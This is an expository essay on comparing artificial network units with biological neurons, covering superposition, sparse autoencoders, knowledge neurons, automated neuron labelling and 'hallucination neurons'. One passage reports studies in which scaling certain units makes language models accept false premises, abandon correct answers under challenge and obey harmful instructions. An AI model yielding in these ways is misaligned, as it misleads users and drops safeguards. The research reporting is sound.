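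The number of things a network has to represent also matters. The word-list networks had 200 hidden units for 30 letters, so every letter could have its own unit. With 2,000 letters there would have been too few units for this, however ambiguous the blends were.

Superposition in Elhage and colleagues' sense is a way of storing features, and a trained network has it whatever the input. The superposition catastrophe, by contrast, occurs when particular patterns are active at the same time. The pentagon always has superposition, but the catastrophe occurs only when certain combinations of features are active, such as 1 and 3.

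The catastrophe can also occur without superposition. The earlier distributed code for a cat, a dog and a horse has as many units as animals, but if the units can only be on or off, any two animals together turn on all three units, so the pairs look the same. If the activations add up instead, the pairs can be told apart, since a cat and a dog give (2, 1, 1) and a cat and a horse give (1, 2, 1). Whether a distributed code causes ambiguity therefore depends on both the code and how the units combine their inputs.

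### Other causes of polysemantic units

Finding a polysemantic unit doesn't prove that a network has superposition. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible explanations. The first is that features are at right angles to one another but not lined up with the units. In the earlier example, two cells carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, so each cell responds to both quantities even though there are enough cells for each quantity to have its own. The other explanations are features that the network represents non-linearly and codes that have no separate features.

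Which features share a unit also depends largely on a network's random starting weights. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of small networks that were identical except for those weights. Each network had to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in a pair had many features in common but distributed them differently over their units. When the researchers matched each unit with the one in the other network that carried the most similar features, almost all the correlations were below 0.5.

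Units could become polysemantic by chance even in a network with enough units to represent each feature separately. Before training, some units will respond weakly to two unrelated features because their weights are random. If both responses happen to be useful, training may strengthen both, and it will separate them only if sharing a unit causes errors or is otherwise penalized. Polysemantic units in such a network would not be a sign that it had too few units.

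### Mixed selectivity in the monkey brain

Neuroscientists have a similar concept, mixed selectivity, for cells that respond to several aspects of a task at once. In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember which objects they had seen and in what order. Many cells responded to combinations of the objects and the type of task. Even after the researchers removed individual cells' selectivity for one aspect of the task, they could still decode that aspect from the activity of the whole population.

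Two cells can together identify an object that neither can identify alone. Suppose a monkey sees object A or B and later has to either recognise it or recall it. One cell fires for A in the recognition task and for B in the recall task. A second cell fires in the recognition task whatever the object. Averaged over the two tasks, neither cell fires more for A than for B. But when the second cell is active, the task is recognition, so the first cell's firing means the object is A.

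de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, call mixed selectivity "the biological counterpart of polysemanticity". This is fair as a description of what a single element responds to. Cells and units of both kinds look confusing when a researcher records one at a time, and both can be informative in a group.

But the usual explanations are almost opposite. Superposition fits many features into fewer dimensions, which makes the features interfere with each other. Mixed selectivity, as Rigotti and colleagues explain it, spreads a few task variables over more dimensions, so that downstream cells can compute more functions of them with a simple weighted sum. The XOR network described earlier works the same way, since its unit for "both inputs on" allows a simple weighted sum to compute the output.

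The variables were also related in different ways. The experimenters combined the monkeys' objects and tasks within one overall task, whereas cats and cars in an image network have no obvious connection. A prefrontal cell could have both kinds of response, for both reasons, but researchers can't tell from recordings of a single task whether the cortex also stores more features than it has cells. Longon and colleagues consider it uncertain whether brains use superposition at all.

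### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and not units, researchers need a way to find the directions. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they train on the activations of the network under study. It converts a list of activations, a, into a longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

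f = TopK(E·a + b)

a ≈ D·f

E and D are tables of weights and b is a list of biases. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, although some versions penalize large entries instead. Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt list as close to the original as possible. Each entry of f has its own direction, which is a column of D, and researchers treat the entry as a candidate feature. They look for its meaning as they would for a unit's, by collecting the inputs that activate it most.

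This works for the pentagon because most inputs that contain any feature contain only one. Those inputs lie on five lines running outwards from the centre when plotted on a graph. A sparse autoencoder with five entries, only one of which may be active at a time, rebuilds them best by learning the five directions, and it needs no labels to do so. But it can't undo the catastrophe. When features 1 and 3 are both present, it will output feature 2, because feature 2 alone reproduces the two numbers exactly.

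According to Longon and colleagues, the entries are often far easier to interpret than the units, and this success has shifted attention away from single neurons. It also offered an explanation for the confusing responses in earlier work. A unit that responds to cats and cars doesn't need a meaning that covers both, because it is one of many units that contribute to a cat feature and to a car feature. Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its activations, which they can't do cleanly with a unit that affects several things.

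However, the directions are not a final list of what a network represents. Longon and colleagues acknowledge known problems with consistency and identifiability, citing *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (Paulo and Belrose) and *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* (Leask and others). The researcher also decides how many entries the list has. A short list might have one entry for dogs, while a longer one has separate entries for terriers and poodles. Plaut and McClelland raised the same difficulty with their example of a piece of toast.

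It isn't clear what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues consider several definitions and prefer one in which a feature is a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a large enough network. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. The main alternative to studying single units is to study features, but this definition of a feature still relies on a hypothetical network in which single units have clear meanings.

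### Separating features before comparing networks with brains

Superposition affects comparisons between two systems as well as the interpretation of one. Suppose a unit in one network carries a single feature, and the most similar unit in another carries that feature mixed equally with two others. Longon and colleagues calculate that if the features are independent, the correlation between the units is only 1/√3, or about 0.58, even if both networks represent the same features.

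To test whether this matters, they trained sparse autoencoders on the pairs of small networks and compared the autoencoders' entries instead of the networks' units. The match improved considerably for networks with 16 or 32 units but got worse for those with 8, perhaps because these had fewer features in common. Pairs of full-sized image networks also matched better in their deeper layers, although an intermediate layer of one design, ResNet50, matched less well.

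They then used image networks to predict brain scans of four people who had each looked at 10,000 photographs. Each prediction was a weighted sum of either a layer's units or the autoencoder's entries. For the person whose results they report in detail, the entries predicted activity in the higher visual areas better than the units did, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. The other three people showed similar patterns.

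Separating the features with an autoencoder helps, even though a weighted sum can already mix units in any proportion, because the autoencoder isn't linear. In the pentagon, no weighted sum of the two stored numbers is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the other four. The interference goes away only after subtracting a threshold and setting negative results to zero.

Longon and colleagues can't check which features the full-sized networks store, so they accept that the autoencoders may have built new and useful quantities instead of recovering existing ones. They also separated features only on the network's side, because there is too little brain data to train a reliable autoencoder. The improvement is good evidence that a layer's units are not the best starting point for predicting a brain scan. We can learn little from it about individual cells, because scans can't pick them out.

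### Axes that recur in different systems

If features were free to lie in any direction, single units would be no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues tested this for brains and for networks trained on images or sounds in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025, first released in 2024). They matched each element of one system with the most similar element of another, then rotated one system's axes and matched them again. Rotation replaces every element with a mixture but keeps all the distances between activation patterns, as in the earlier example of two networks that represent cats and dogs. If the match gets worse after rotation, the original axes were special.

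Khosla and colleagues found consistent axes across different people, across networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. This is some of the best evidence for comparing single elements, because the standard methods ignore the axes and can't detect such agreement. The team also found that the original axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring than rotated ones. Whittington and Dorrell's argument from energy use leads to a similar expectation.

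Artificial networks also have units selective for categories such as faces and food, according to *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*. These categories have no special importance to the networks, so their importance to people can't fully explain the axes. One likely cause is the activation function. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that activations in trained networks cluster around the axes on which this function acts, and that changing those axes moves the clusters to match. The task may also contribute. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that hard tasks have so few good solutions that networks and brains converge even on the same axes.

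Language models also show the effect, but only weakly. De Varda and colleagues tested 12 of them, using values from the residual stream rather than the units of the feed-forward blocks. They compared one model with each of the others on 627 sentences. The average correlation between matched axes was 0.27 and fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. They also matched the models' axes with brain scans of people who had read the same sentences. In two experiments, the correlations fell after rotation from 0.065 to 0.054 and from 0.071 to 0.052. These correlations and the drops in them are small, but the average fell for all 12 models in both experiments.

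The researchers then searched for the rotation that gave the best match. It did better than the original axes in every model and comparison, so they call the axes "partially canonical". In sensory areas of the brain and in image networks, the original axes are much closer to the best rotation. The effect in language models was close to zero before training and grew during training. The residual stream has no activation function that acts on each number separately, so the explanation for ordinary units doesn't apply to it directly. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the changes to each weight separately.

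A polysemantic unit can be a privileged axis without having a clear meaning, because a privileged axis only has to carry more information about something than a random mixture does. Longon and colleagues suggest that networks might converge on similar ways of mixing features. A unit that responds to cats and cars in one network could then have a counterpart that responds to the same combination in another.

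### Whether to compare a cell with a unit or with a feature

Like a cell, a unit with an activation function produces its own output, which is all that the next elements receive from it. A feature spread over many units has no such output. An autoencoder calculates the feature's strength, but the network under study may never compute that number. For questions about parts, such as how many elements respond to something or what happens when one is lost, a unit is therefore a better match for a cell than a feature is, though one cell may do the work of several units.

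For questions about what a network represents, a feature is often a better match for a biological neuron than a unit is. Suppose a model has no unit for Jennifer Aniston but has a direction that responds to her face and her written name. That direction responds more like a concept cell than any of the model's units do. Someone who compared only units with cells would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent her. Comparing features with cells favors the network instead, because researchers can search thousands of directions in it but can't do an equivalent search in a patient with a few dozen recorded cells.

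Concept cells may also differ less from polysemantic units than their names suggest. Waydo and colleagues estimate that a typical concept cell responds to dozens of things, and nobody knows how many of those are related. The contrast between cells and directions is also doubtful in the visual cortex. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes cells in V4, a mid-level visual area, whose firing rises steadily along an axis from the images that activate them least to those that activate them most. The firing of such a cell reflects an image's position along a direction in the space of possible images, as the firing of Chang and Tsao's face cells does in face space.

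Comparing individual units with individual cells is reasonable when researchers compare many of each and check, as Khosla and colleagues did, that the match gets worse when the axes are rotated. Researchers can't run this check on a single unit and cell picked out because both respond to something memorable, since one pair has no axes to rotate.

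## Named neurons in language models

Researchers have named units in language models "knowledge neurons", "skill neurons", "safety neurons" and "hallucination neurons". Calling a unit a "knowledge neuron" is a stronger claim than calling a CLIP unit the "Spider-Man unit", because it describes what the unit supposedly does for the model, not just what it responds to. Experiments usually show that the chosen units have some effect on the output. There is much less evidence that the name describes this effect, or that the model relies on those few units rather than on many others like them.

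### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the units that express particular facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They studied BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks and has 12 layers of 3,072 units. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ...", BERT assigns a probability to each possible word.

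Dai and colleagues gave each unit a score for each prompt:

score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(t·a) dt

Here a is the unit's normal activation, P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is its rate of change. In practice, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the changes. As the formula is written, the score is P(a) − P(0), which is how much silencing the unit would lower the probability. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the unit at zero, the unit scores 0.15.

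For each prompt, the researchers kept the units that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then compared about nine wordings of each fact and kept the units that most wordings shared, which should remove units that respond only to a particular phrase. They first required 70% of the wordings to share a unit, then adjusted this threshold for each type of fact until the average was between two and five units. The final average of 4.13 units per fact is weak evidence that BERT stores facts compactly, because the researchers chose the range in advance.

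Setting a fact's units to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When the researchers instead chose units for their high activations, both changes were below 2%. These percentages are relative, so a 29% drop lowers a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, which may still leave "Dublin" as BERT's first choice. The suppression test also partly repeats the selection method, which gives a unit a high score if silencing it lowers the probability.

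The evidence that the units are specific is stronger. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 units on average, while facts of different types shared only 0.09. Dai and colleagues also tested the units on new sentences from the web. Average activation was 0.485 for sentences that mentioned both halves of the units' fact and 0.019 for those that mentioned only the first half. The units for Ireland's capital responded strongly to sentences that called Dublin the capital and much less to one that called it an iconic destination. But the sentences that drew the strong response also contained the word "capital", so units that respond to a familiar phrase would produce the same result.

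### The same method finds grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same selection method to a task that involves no facts, in which BERT had to choose a word like "this" or "these" to match a noun. The method found one unit for singular words and another for plural ones. It selected the plural unit for every noun that the researchers paired with "these" or "those", and never for the singular pairs. Silencing the plural unit made plural words less likely, including words such as "both" and "several" that the researchers had not used to find it. The method found about as few units for grammar as for facts, and they were in the same upper layers.

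However, the plural unit does not quite follow the rule of grammar. Silencing it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that usually comes before a plural but can describe something singular, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the unit reflects which words tend to occur together. Silencing the chosen units reversed BERT's preference for the correct word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

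They also tested ROME, a method that edits the weights of a feed-forward block. Edited models gave the intended answer more than 96% of the time, but the change often failed to carry over to equivalent statements. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still linked Ottawa with the capital of Canada when the sentence began with Ottawa. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

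Niu and colleagues conclude that the knowledge neuron thesis is "at best, an oversimplification". They argue that feed-forward blocks store patterns of word use rather than knowledge, and that the rest of the model determines the final output.

The grammar units show that a unit can pass the suppression test without having anything to do with facts, so the word "knowledge" comes from the prompts the researchers chose. A model could still have units for facts as well as for grammar. The failed edits are a more serious problem for the thesis. A person who believes that Canada's capital is Rome also believes that Rome is the capital of Canada, but a model might store the two directions separately, so that editing one leaves the other intact. The failed edits are therefore good evidence against a single store for each fact, and weaker evidence against storing each association in a few places.

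### Labels written by another model

Dai and colleagues started with a fact and looked for its units. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, started with the units and had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 in GPT-2 XL. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts of 64 tokens that activate the unit strongly, and writes a short explanation of what the unit responds to.
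2. GPT-4 then sees only the explanation and some other text, and guesses the unit's activation for every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *language models can explain neurons in language models*. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the units with good explanations were "not very interesting". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) counted about 1,700 units with scores of at least 0.8, still only 0.6% of the total.

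Even a high score can be misleading. Huang and colleagues point out that the score comes from ten excerpts, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it. The explanation will almost certainly get a high score, although it is wrong about one of the two years.

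Huang and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's top-scoring explanations on sentences written for the purpose. The units responded to only 64% of the examples that their explanations covered. The explanations also covered only half of the words that activated the units in a large body of text. For example, a unit explained as "days of the week" failed to respond to "Thursday" in one sentence but did respond to part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. The test was strict in one respect, because it counted any activation above zero as a response, whereas GPT-4 had based its explanations on strong activations.

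They then checked whether the model uses the units as the explanations suggest. If a group of units represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving those units the activations they have for the year 2000 should make the model answer "2001". The researchers ran swaps like this on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, starting with the units whose GPT-4 explanations had scored highest. Except for the units for numbers, this worked no better than choosing units at random.

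Choosing units by how closely their activations followed the concept worked much better. In the model's first layer, the top 20% of units chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. GPT-2 XL therefore has units that matter for these concepts, but GPT-4's explanations were a poor way to find them. These units work in groups of hundreds, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single unit changed the model's answer in the expected way.

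OpenAI acknowledged that an explanation of this kind describes what activates a unit but not what the unit does next. A unit that is active at full stops might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. *ADAG* (2026) therefore gives each group of units two descriptions, one of the inputs that activate the group and one of the words that the group makes more or less likely.

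A polysemantic unit may also need more than one explanation. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had language models split each unit's strongest responses into separate concepts and refine the description of each over several rounds. They found an average of 2.2 to 2.5 concepts per unit in two small models and 4.5 to 5.5 in a larger one, Llama-3.1-8B. The refined descriptions had average scores between 0.39 and 0.66, which are not directly comparable with the scores from 2023 because each description only had to account for its own concept.

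According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a high score may reflect the guessing model's skill at spotting patterns rather than a good description. Newer methods ask a model for yes-or-no judgements, but these can also go wrong. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a simple rule that ignored the explanation scored higher than the language model on 735 of 1,001 scoring runs and lower on 89.

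### What a guarantee can cover

A label that fits a neuron on a small sample of inputs may not fit it on other inputs. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how large this error can be. They treat labelling as the reverse of training, since the researcher looks for a concept that matches part of a network instead of a network that matches a human concept. This lets them use results from machine learning theory.

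Suppose a researcher compares a unit with m candidate concepts on n randomly chosen inputs, and measures how often the unit and the concept agree on whether something is present. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the measured agreement for every concept is within this distance of its true value:

√( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 concepts and 10,000 inputs, there is at least a 95% chance that every concept's score in the sample is within 0.023 of its true score. If so, the true score of the concept that does best in the sample is at most 0.046 below that of the best concept on the list. Precision is calculated only from inputs that activate the unit. If there are 500 of these, the margin of error for each score rises from 0.023 to about 0.10.

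Agreement needs fewer inputs than the other measures to estimate reliably, but high agreement can be misleading when a concept is rare, just as high accuracy can be misleading for a cell that seldom fires. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a unit and a concept agree on 95% of inputs, although the concept is present in fewer than 2% of the inputs that activate the unit.

Yan and colleagues also offer a way to check whether a label is stable. They resample the original inputs 100 times, allowing repeats, and label the unit each time. They report the smallest set of labels that covers at least 95 of the 100 results. Under certain assumptions, they can calculate a minimum probability that this set contains the right concept. That concept must be among the candidates and match the unit better than every other candidate by a fixed margin.

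These guarantees cover how well a unit's activations match a concept on inputs like those in the sample, but not whether the network uses the unit. Yan and colleagues give the example of a unit in a medical network that appears to detect cloudy areas in chest X-rays but actually responds to a hospital's markings on the images. If "hospital markings" were not on the list of concepts, the label would be wrong even though the guarantee held. Yan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and image networks, though the mathematics would also apply to a unit in a language model.

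### Hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, report that a tiny share of a model's units can predict when it will hallucinate, or give a plausible but false answer. They asked models each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each unit, they measured how much it contributed to its layer's output while the model was producing the answer itself. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the false answers, with a penalty that pushed most units' weights to zero. The units that kept a positive weight are the "H-Neurons".

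Across six models, the classifiers used between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 units. For Gemma-3-4B, that was about 35 of 348,160 units. On new answers to trivia questions, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random units. They usually also worked on questions about things that do not exist, but for Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier did worse on these questions than one that used random units.

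Gao and colleagues tested what the units do by multiplying the units' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise, followed misleading information in the prompt, gave up a correct answer when challenged, or obeyed a harmful instruction. These kinds of compliance generally became more common as the factor rose. The average increase per unit of the factor was about 3 percentage points for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones, or roughly 9 and 7 points between silencing the units and tripling their activations. The rise was not always steady; for example, as the factor increased, Gemma-3-4B gave in to challenges more often at first and then less often.

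Gao and colleagues started with a different name for the units, but they conclude that the units represent a general tendency to comply and that hallucination is one result of it. They used a classifier to select units that predicted false answers, but their experiments on the units' effects mostly measured other behavior.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search with a slightly different procedure in Gemma-3-4B and MedGemma, a medical version of the same model. They used three sets of questions and found between two and nine units each time. The units again predicted false answers, with areas under the curve from 0.61 to 0.97. The researchers then silenced or doubled the units in two of the six cases and measured how many answers were correct:

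| Model and questions | Unchanged | Units silenced | Units doubled | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues see this as confirmation that the units have a causal effect, because the drops from silencing them were statistically significant. But their significance test compared the model with these units silenced to the unchanged model, not to the model with random units from the same layers silenced. In MedGemma, silencing the random units raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the drop from silencing the chosen ones.

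Silencing these units made the answers slightly less accurate, which also fits poorly with the name. If the units caused hallucinations, silencing them might be expected to improve accuracy. Some of the drop could come from refusals, which Cavus and colleagues label as incorrect. They also did not test the models' other abilities after silencing the units, and they acknowledge that general damage could explain the result.

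Their other checks show that the classifier could have used other units instead. In Gemma-3-4B, 19 of the 22 chosen units had activations that correlated above 0.7 with those of a unit the classifier had left out. When several units carry nearly the same signal, the penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. Under a different penalty, which spreads the weight over similar units, at most a quarter of the chosen units ranked among the top choices. No unit appeared in the results for all three sets of questions. So the small number of H-Neurons is partly a product of the method, like the small number of knowledge neurons per fact, and many more units may carry the same information.

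### A language network

Some researchers borrow both a name and a method from neuroscience. To find the areas of a person's brain that process language, neuroscientists scan the person reading sentences and then similar but meaningless text, such as strings of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences form the person's language network. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM language network*, used this kind of contrast to select units in language models. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), ablating the selected units significantly impaired the models' performance on language tasks.

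This method has an advantage over naming a striking unit, because researchers fix the contrast in advance and can apply it to any model. It selects a group of units, so the result does not depend on any single unit having a clear meaning. The comparison with the brain is also between groups. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) reports that language models' internal activity can predict how the human language network responds to new sentences, but does not claim a one-to-one correspondence.

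The human language network is so called partly because it responds much less to things other than language. This selectivity is harder to establish in a language model, which receives both arithmetic problems and stories as text. If ablating the "language" units also ruined a model's arithmetic, they might be important for the model's performance in general, not just for language. The conclusion also depends on which units they are compared with. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer*, which extends the method to mathematics and to reasoning about other people's thoughts, compares the selected units both with random ones and with those that respond least during the task.

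Narrower names can be easier to test. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) looks for units that serve several kinds of grammatical agreement, and *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) looks for units that matter for particular parts of speech in Llama-3. In the second study, ablating the verb units changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random units. For nouns, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%. These large differences support a link between the units and the parts of speech. The paper draws an analogy with the human brain, but the ablations would support that link equally well if brains handled verbs completely differently.

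## What the word "neuron" adds to a claim about an artificial network

The table below puts the five questions about what a neuron "is for" to concept cells and to three kinds of artificial unit.

| Question | Concept cells | CLIP's multimodal units | Object detectors | Knowledge neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What operation does it perform? | Many sums in its dendrites, then spikes | One weighted sum per position, then a rectifier | Usually the same | One weighted sum per token, then a fixed function |
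| What does it respond to? | A familiar person or thing, in pictures and sometimes names | A subject in photographs, drawings and written words, plus related things | One kind of object, with many false alarms | Sentences that express a fact, or familiar word patterns |
| How many share the job? | Perhaps millions | One or a few for some subjects, mixtures for most | Up to 37 for one object | About four by one method, probably more |
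| Does the system use the response? | Nobody has silenced them to find out | Yes, for the few units tested | Sometimes | Yes, to some extent |
| What role does it play? | Probably memory | Helps match pictures to captions | Helps sort pictures into classes | In dispute |

Cells and units are most alike in what they respond to, and this similarity made the comparison famous. They differ most in the operation they perform and in their role. Researchers know more about whether a network uses a unit's response than about whether the brain uses a cell's, because they can switch units off. So anyone who cites concept cells to show that a network uses a unit is relying on the case with weaker evidence of use.

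### From a response to a role

A reader who learns that a unit resembles the Halle Berry cell might reason like this:

1. Some cells in the human medial temporal lobe respond to one person in photographs, drawings and written names.
2. These cells serve memory.
3. A unit in an artificial network responds to one person in the same way.
4. So the unit plays a similar role in the network.

Goh and colleagues did not argue this about CLIP, and they set memory aside. But readers can easily fill in the steps of the argument without noticing. The argument fails when someone follows it to its end. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, complain that their field often fails to do this with important lines of argument about artificial networks.

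The first three statements can all be true and the fourth false. The argument also needs the assumption that anything that responds in this way probably serves memory, and the responses alone can't support that assumption. Even for the cells, the evidence for a role in memory came from other findings. Patients who lose the region can't form new memories. The cells fire during recall before the patient says the name, and they can learn a new pairing within a few trials. Nobody has observed anything like this in CLIP's units, whose weights stay fixed after training.

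The responses add little evidence that the unit serves memory. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that it does and a 90% chance that it only helps match pictures to captions. If 80% of units of either kind would respond to photographs, drawings and names, seeing this unit do so leaves the chance at 10%. If 80% of memory units but only 10% of caption-matching units would respond that way, the chance would rise to 47%, which is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09). CLIP is much closer to the first case, because its training rewards similar responses to a photograph and a drawing whose captions contain the same name.

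Biologists infer the role of a part in one species from its role in another. They can use a mouse's hippocampus to learn about a human one partly because both species inherited it from a common ancestor. In The Transmitter's *Reserve the term ‘model organism’ for biological systems* (2026), Marc Coutanche, a psychologist at Rice University, objects to calling artificial networks "model organisms" because doing so disregards how much this shared history explains. The Transmitter's *AI in neuroscience* includes the opposite view, that treating AI models as model organisms will bring researchers closer to explaining the brain. But that proposal depends on experiments that perturb the models, and it gives no reason to assume the results in advance.

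A shared task might support some of the same inferences as a shared ancestor, if hard tasks have few good solutions. Those inferences would be only as good as the match between the tasks. Matching pictures to captions is somewhat like recognising people, but much less like remembering where one met them.

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) provide some direct evidence on how far one similarity predicts others in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, a conference summary of the work on selective units and brain areas described earlier. They chose units with the same kind of test that neuroscientists use to find face, body and scene areas. If passing this test were a good guide to other responses, the units should have responded to new pictures as the brain areas did. But the median correlation between detailed response patterns was only 0.21 between networks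 and brains, compared with 0.47 between different people's brains. For example, clothing has little effect on the brain's body area, and the units that also preferred bodies failed to reproduce this. Inferring a shared role in memory from a shared preference would be a much larger step.

A closer match would be of limited help, because a unit could predict a cell's firing perfectly and still have a different effect on the rest of its system. The Transmitter's essay *Trading places* illustrates the difference between prediction and explanation with L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease. Its side effects include headaches, so a program might learn to predict from a patient's headaches that the drug is working. But the headaches don't cause the improvement, and taking a painkiller for them wouldn't undo it.

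### Label, hypothesis and evidence

Often "neuron" is only a label, and using it doesn't depend on this inference. Researchers can use "neuron 244" to show each other which part of CLIP to look at, and "unit 244" would work equally well.

The word "neuron" can also suggest experiments. Someone who knows about concept cells may think to show a network drawings and written names as well as photographs. Research on language networks in language models likewise began with a contrast from brain scanning. Wherever a hypothesis comes from, the result of testing it on the network doesn't depend on the brain.

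Researchers also use artificial networks to form hypotheses about brains. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, one of the researchers on the CLIP study, describes finding the same features in different networks and says it is "really tempting" to think they also form in humans. Olah adds that some of the simpler visual features do seem to mirror results from neuroscience. Testing whether humans form the same features as artificial networks requires recordings from brains.

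Calling a unit a "neuron" becomes a problem when someone treats what a biological cell does as evidence about the unit. OpenAI's announcement of the CLIP research went from a resemblance between two responses to a possible "common mechanism" within a few lines. Goh and colleagues were more careful, warning about the name "concept neurons."

### Objections to the vocabulary

Some critics object to a much wider exchange of words. AI took "neuron", "synapse", "learning", "attention" and "hallucination" from the sciences of the brain and mind, which in turn took "encoding", "channel" and "information processing" from engineering and computer science. The critics argue that a borrowed term keeps its old associations, so people look for shared properties and don't examine them carefully enough. For example, attention in psychology means giving priority to signals relevant to a person's task. That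 has little to do with an attention head in a transformer, which calculates how much information to carry from each token to another.

Neuroscience and interpretability research borrow terms from each other, which makes comparisons between biological and artificial neurons harder to judge. If a neuroscientist writes that a cell "encodes" Halle Berry and an interpretability researcher writes that a unit "encodes" Spider-Man, the sentences sound alike partly because the fields now share a vocabulary. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence that the cell and the unit have anything in common.

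The critics don't expect anyone to change the terminology, but they hope people will learn to understand these words differently, as happened with "horsepower". James Watt compared steam engines with the horses they replaced, and set one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds of work a minute. People have used the term for more than two centuries without taking it to imply that engines are animals.

This is a fair hope, but horsepower rests on a measurement that "neuron" lacks. Horses and engines both do work, and Watt measured how much a horse does, so a ten-horsepower engine does the work of ten of his standard horses. Nobody knows how many artificial units do the work of one biological neuron. Estimates range from two layers of units to eight, depending on the kind of network used. Without an established figure, counting neurons is not a sound way to compare a model with a brain.

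The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that the framework of McCulloch and Pitts, where the comparison originated, is "complete rubbish" and that "Nervous systems aren't wired up like that at all." McCulloch and Pitts might have accepted part of this criticism, since they declined to call their model a factual explanation. Later designs have moved even further from biology. According to The Transmitter, transformers are remarkably unlike brains and have no internal dynamics or ability to tell time.

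Cobb makes a strong objection to the argument that units must work like cells because their formula came from a theory of cells. The objection has no bearing on which pictures activate a unit, because a unit such as the Spider-Man unit would respond to the same pictures wherever its formula came from.

Even a correct model of single cells would not settle much about whole networks. As The Transmitter's *The brain in theory, an excerpt* explains, researchers can rearrange the elements of such a model to implement many different things. Two networks can therefore share their elements and have little else in common.

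### Testing the network directly

Claims about artificial units don't need support from biology, because researchers can test them on the network itself. Chris Olah begins his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) by admitting that he knows little about neuroscience, then lists the ways in which artificial networks are easier to study than brains.

In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit's response to millions of pictures, without noise, and study exactly the same units again the next day. They also have every weight, whereas even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would leave out how strongly each cell excites or inhibits the next. Convolutional networks reuse their weights across the picture, so they have fewer different units to study. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million cells, but the early layers of the image network Inception v1 have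 only about 1,000 different units, few enough to study one by one.

Olah also describes more extensive changes than switching units off. In one experiment, researchers made a game-playing network unable to detect a particular enemy while leaving its other abilities intact. In another, researchers rewrote a large part of an image network from scratch and put their version into the original. If a network still works with such a replacement, that is strong evidence that the researchers understand what the original part did.

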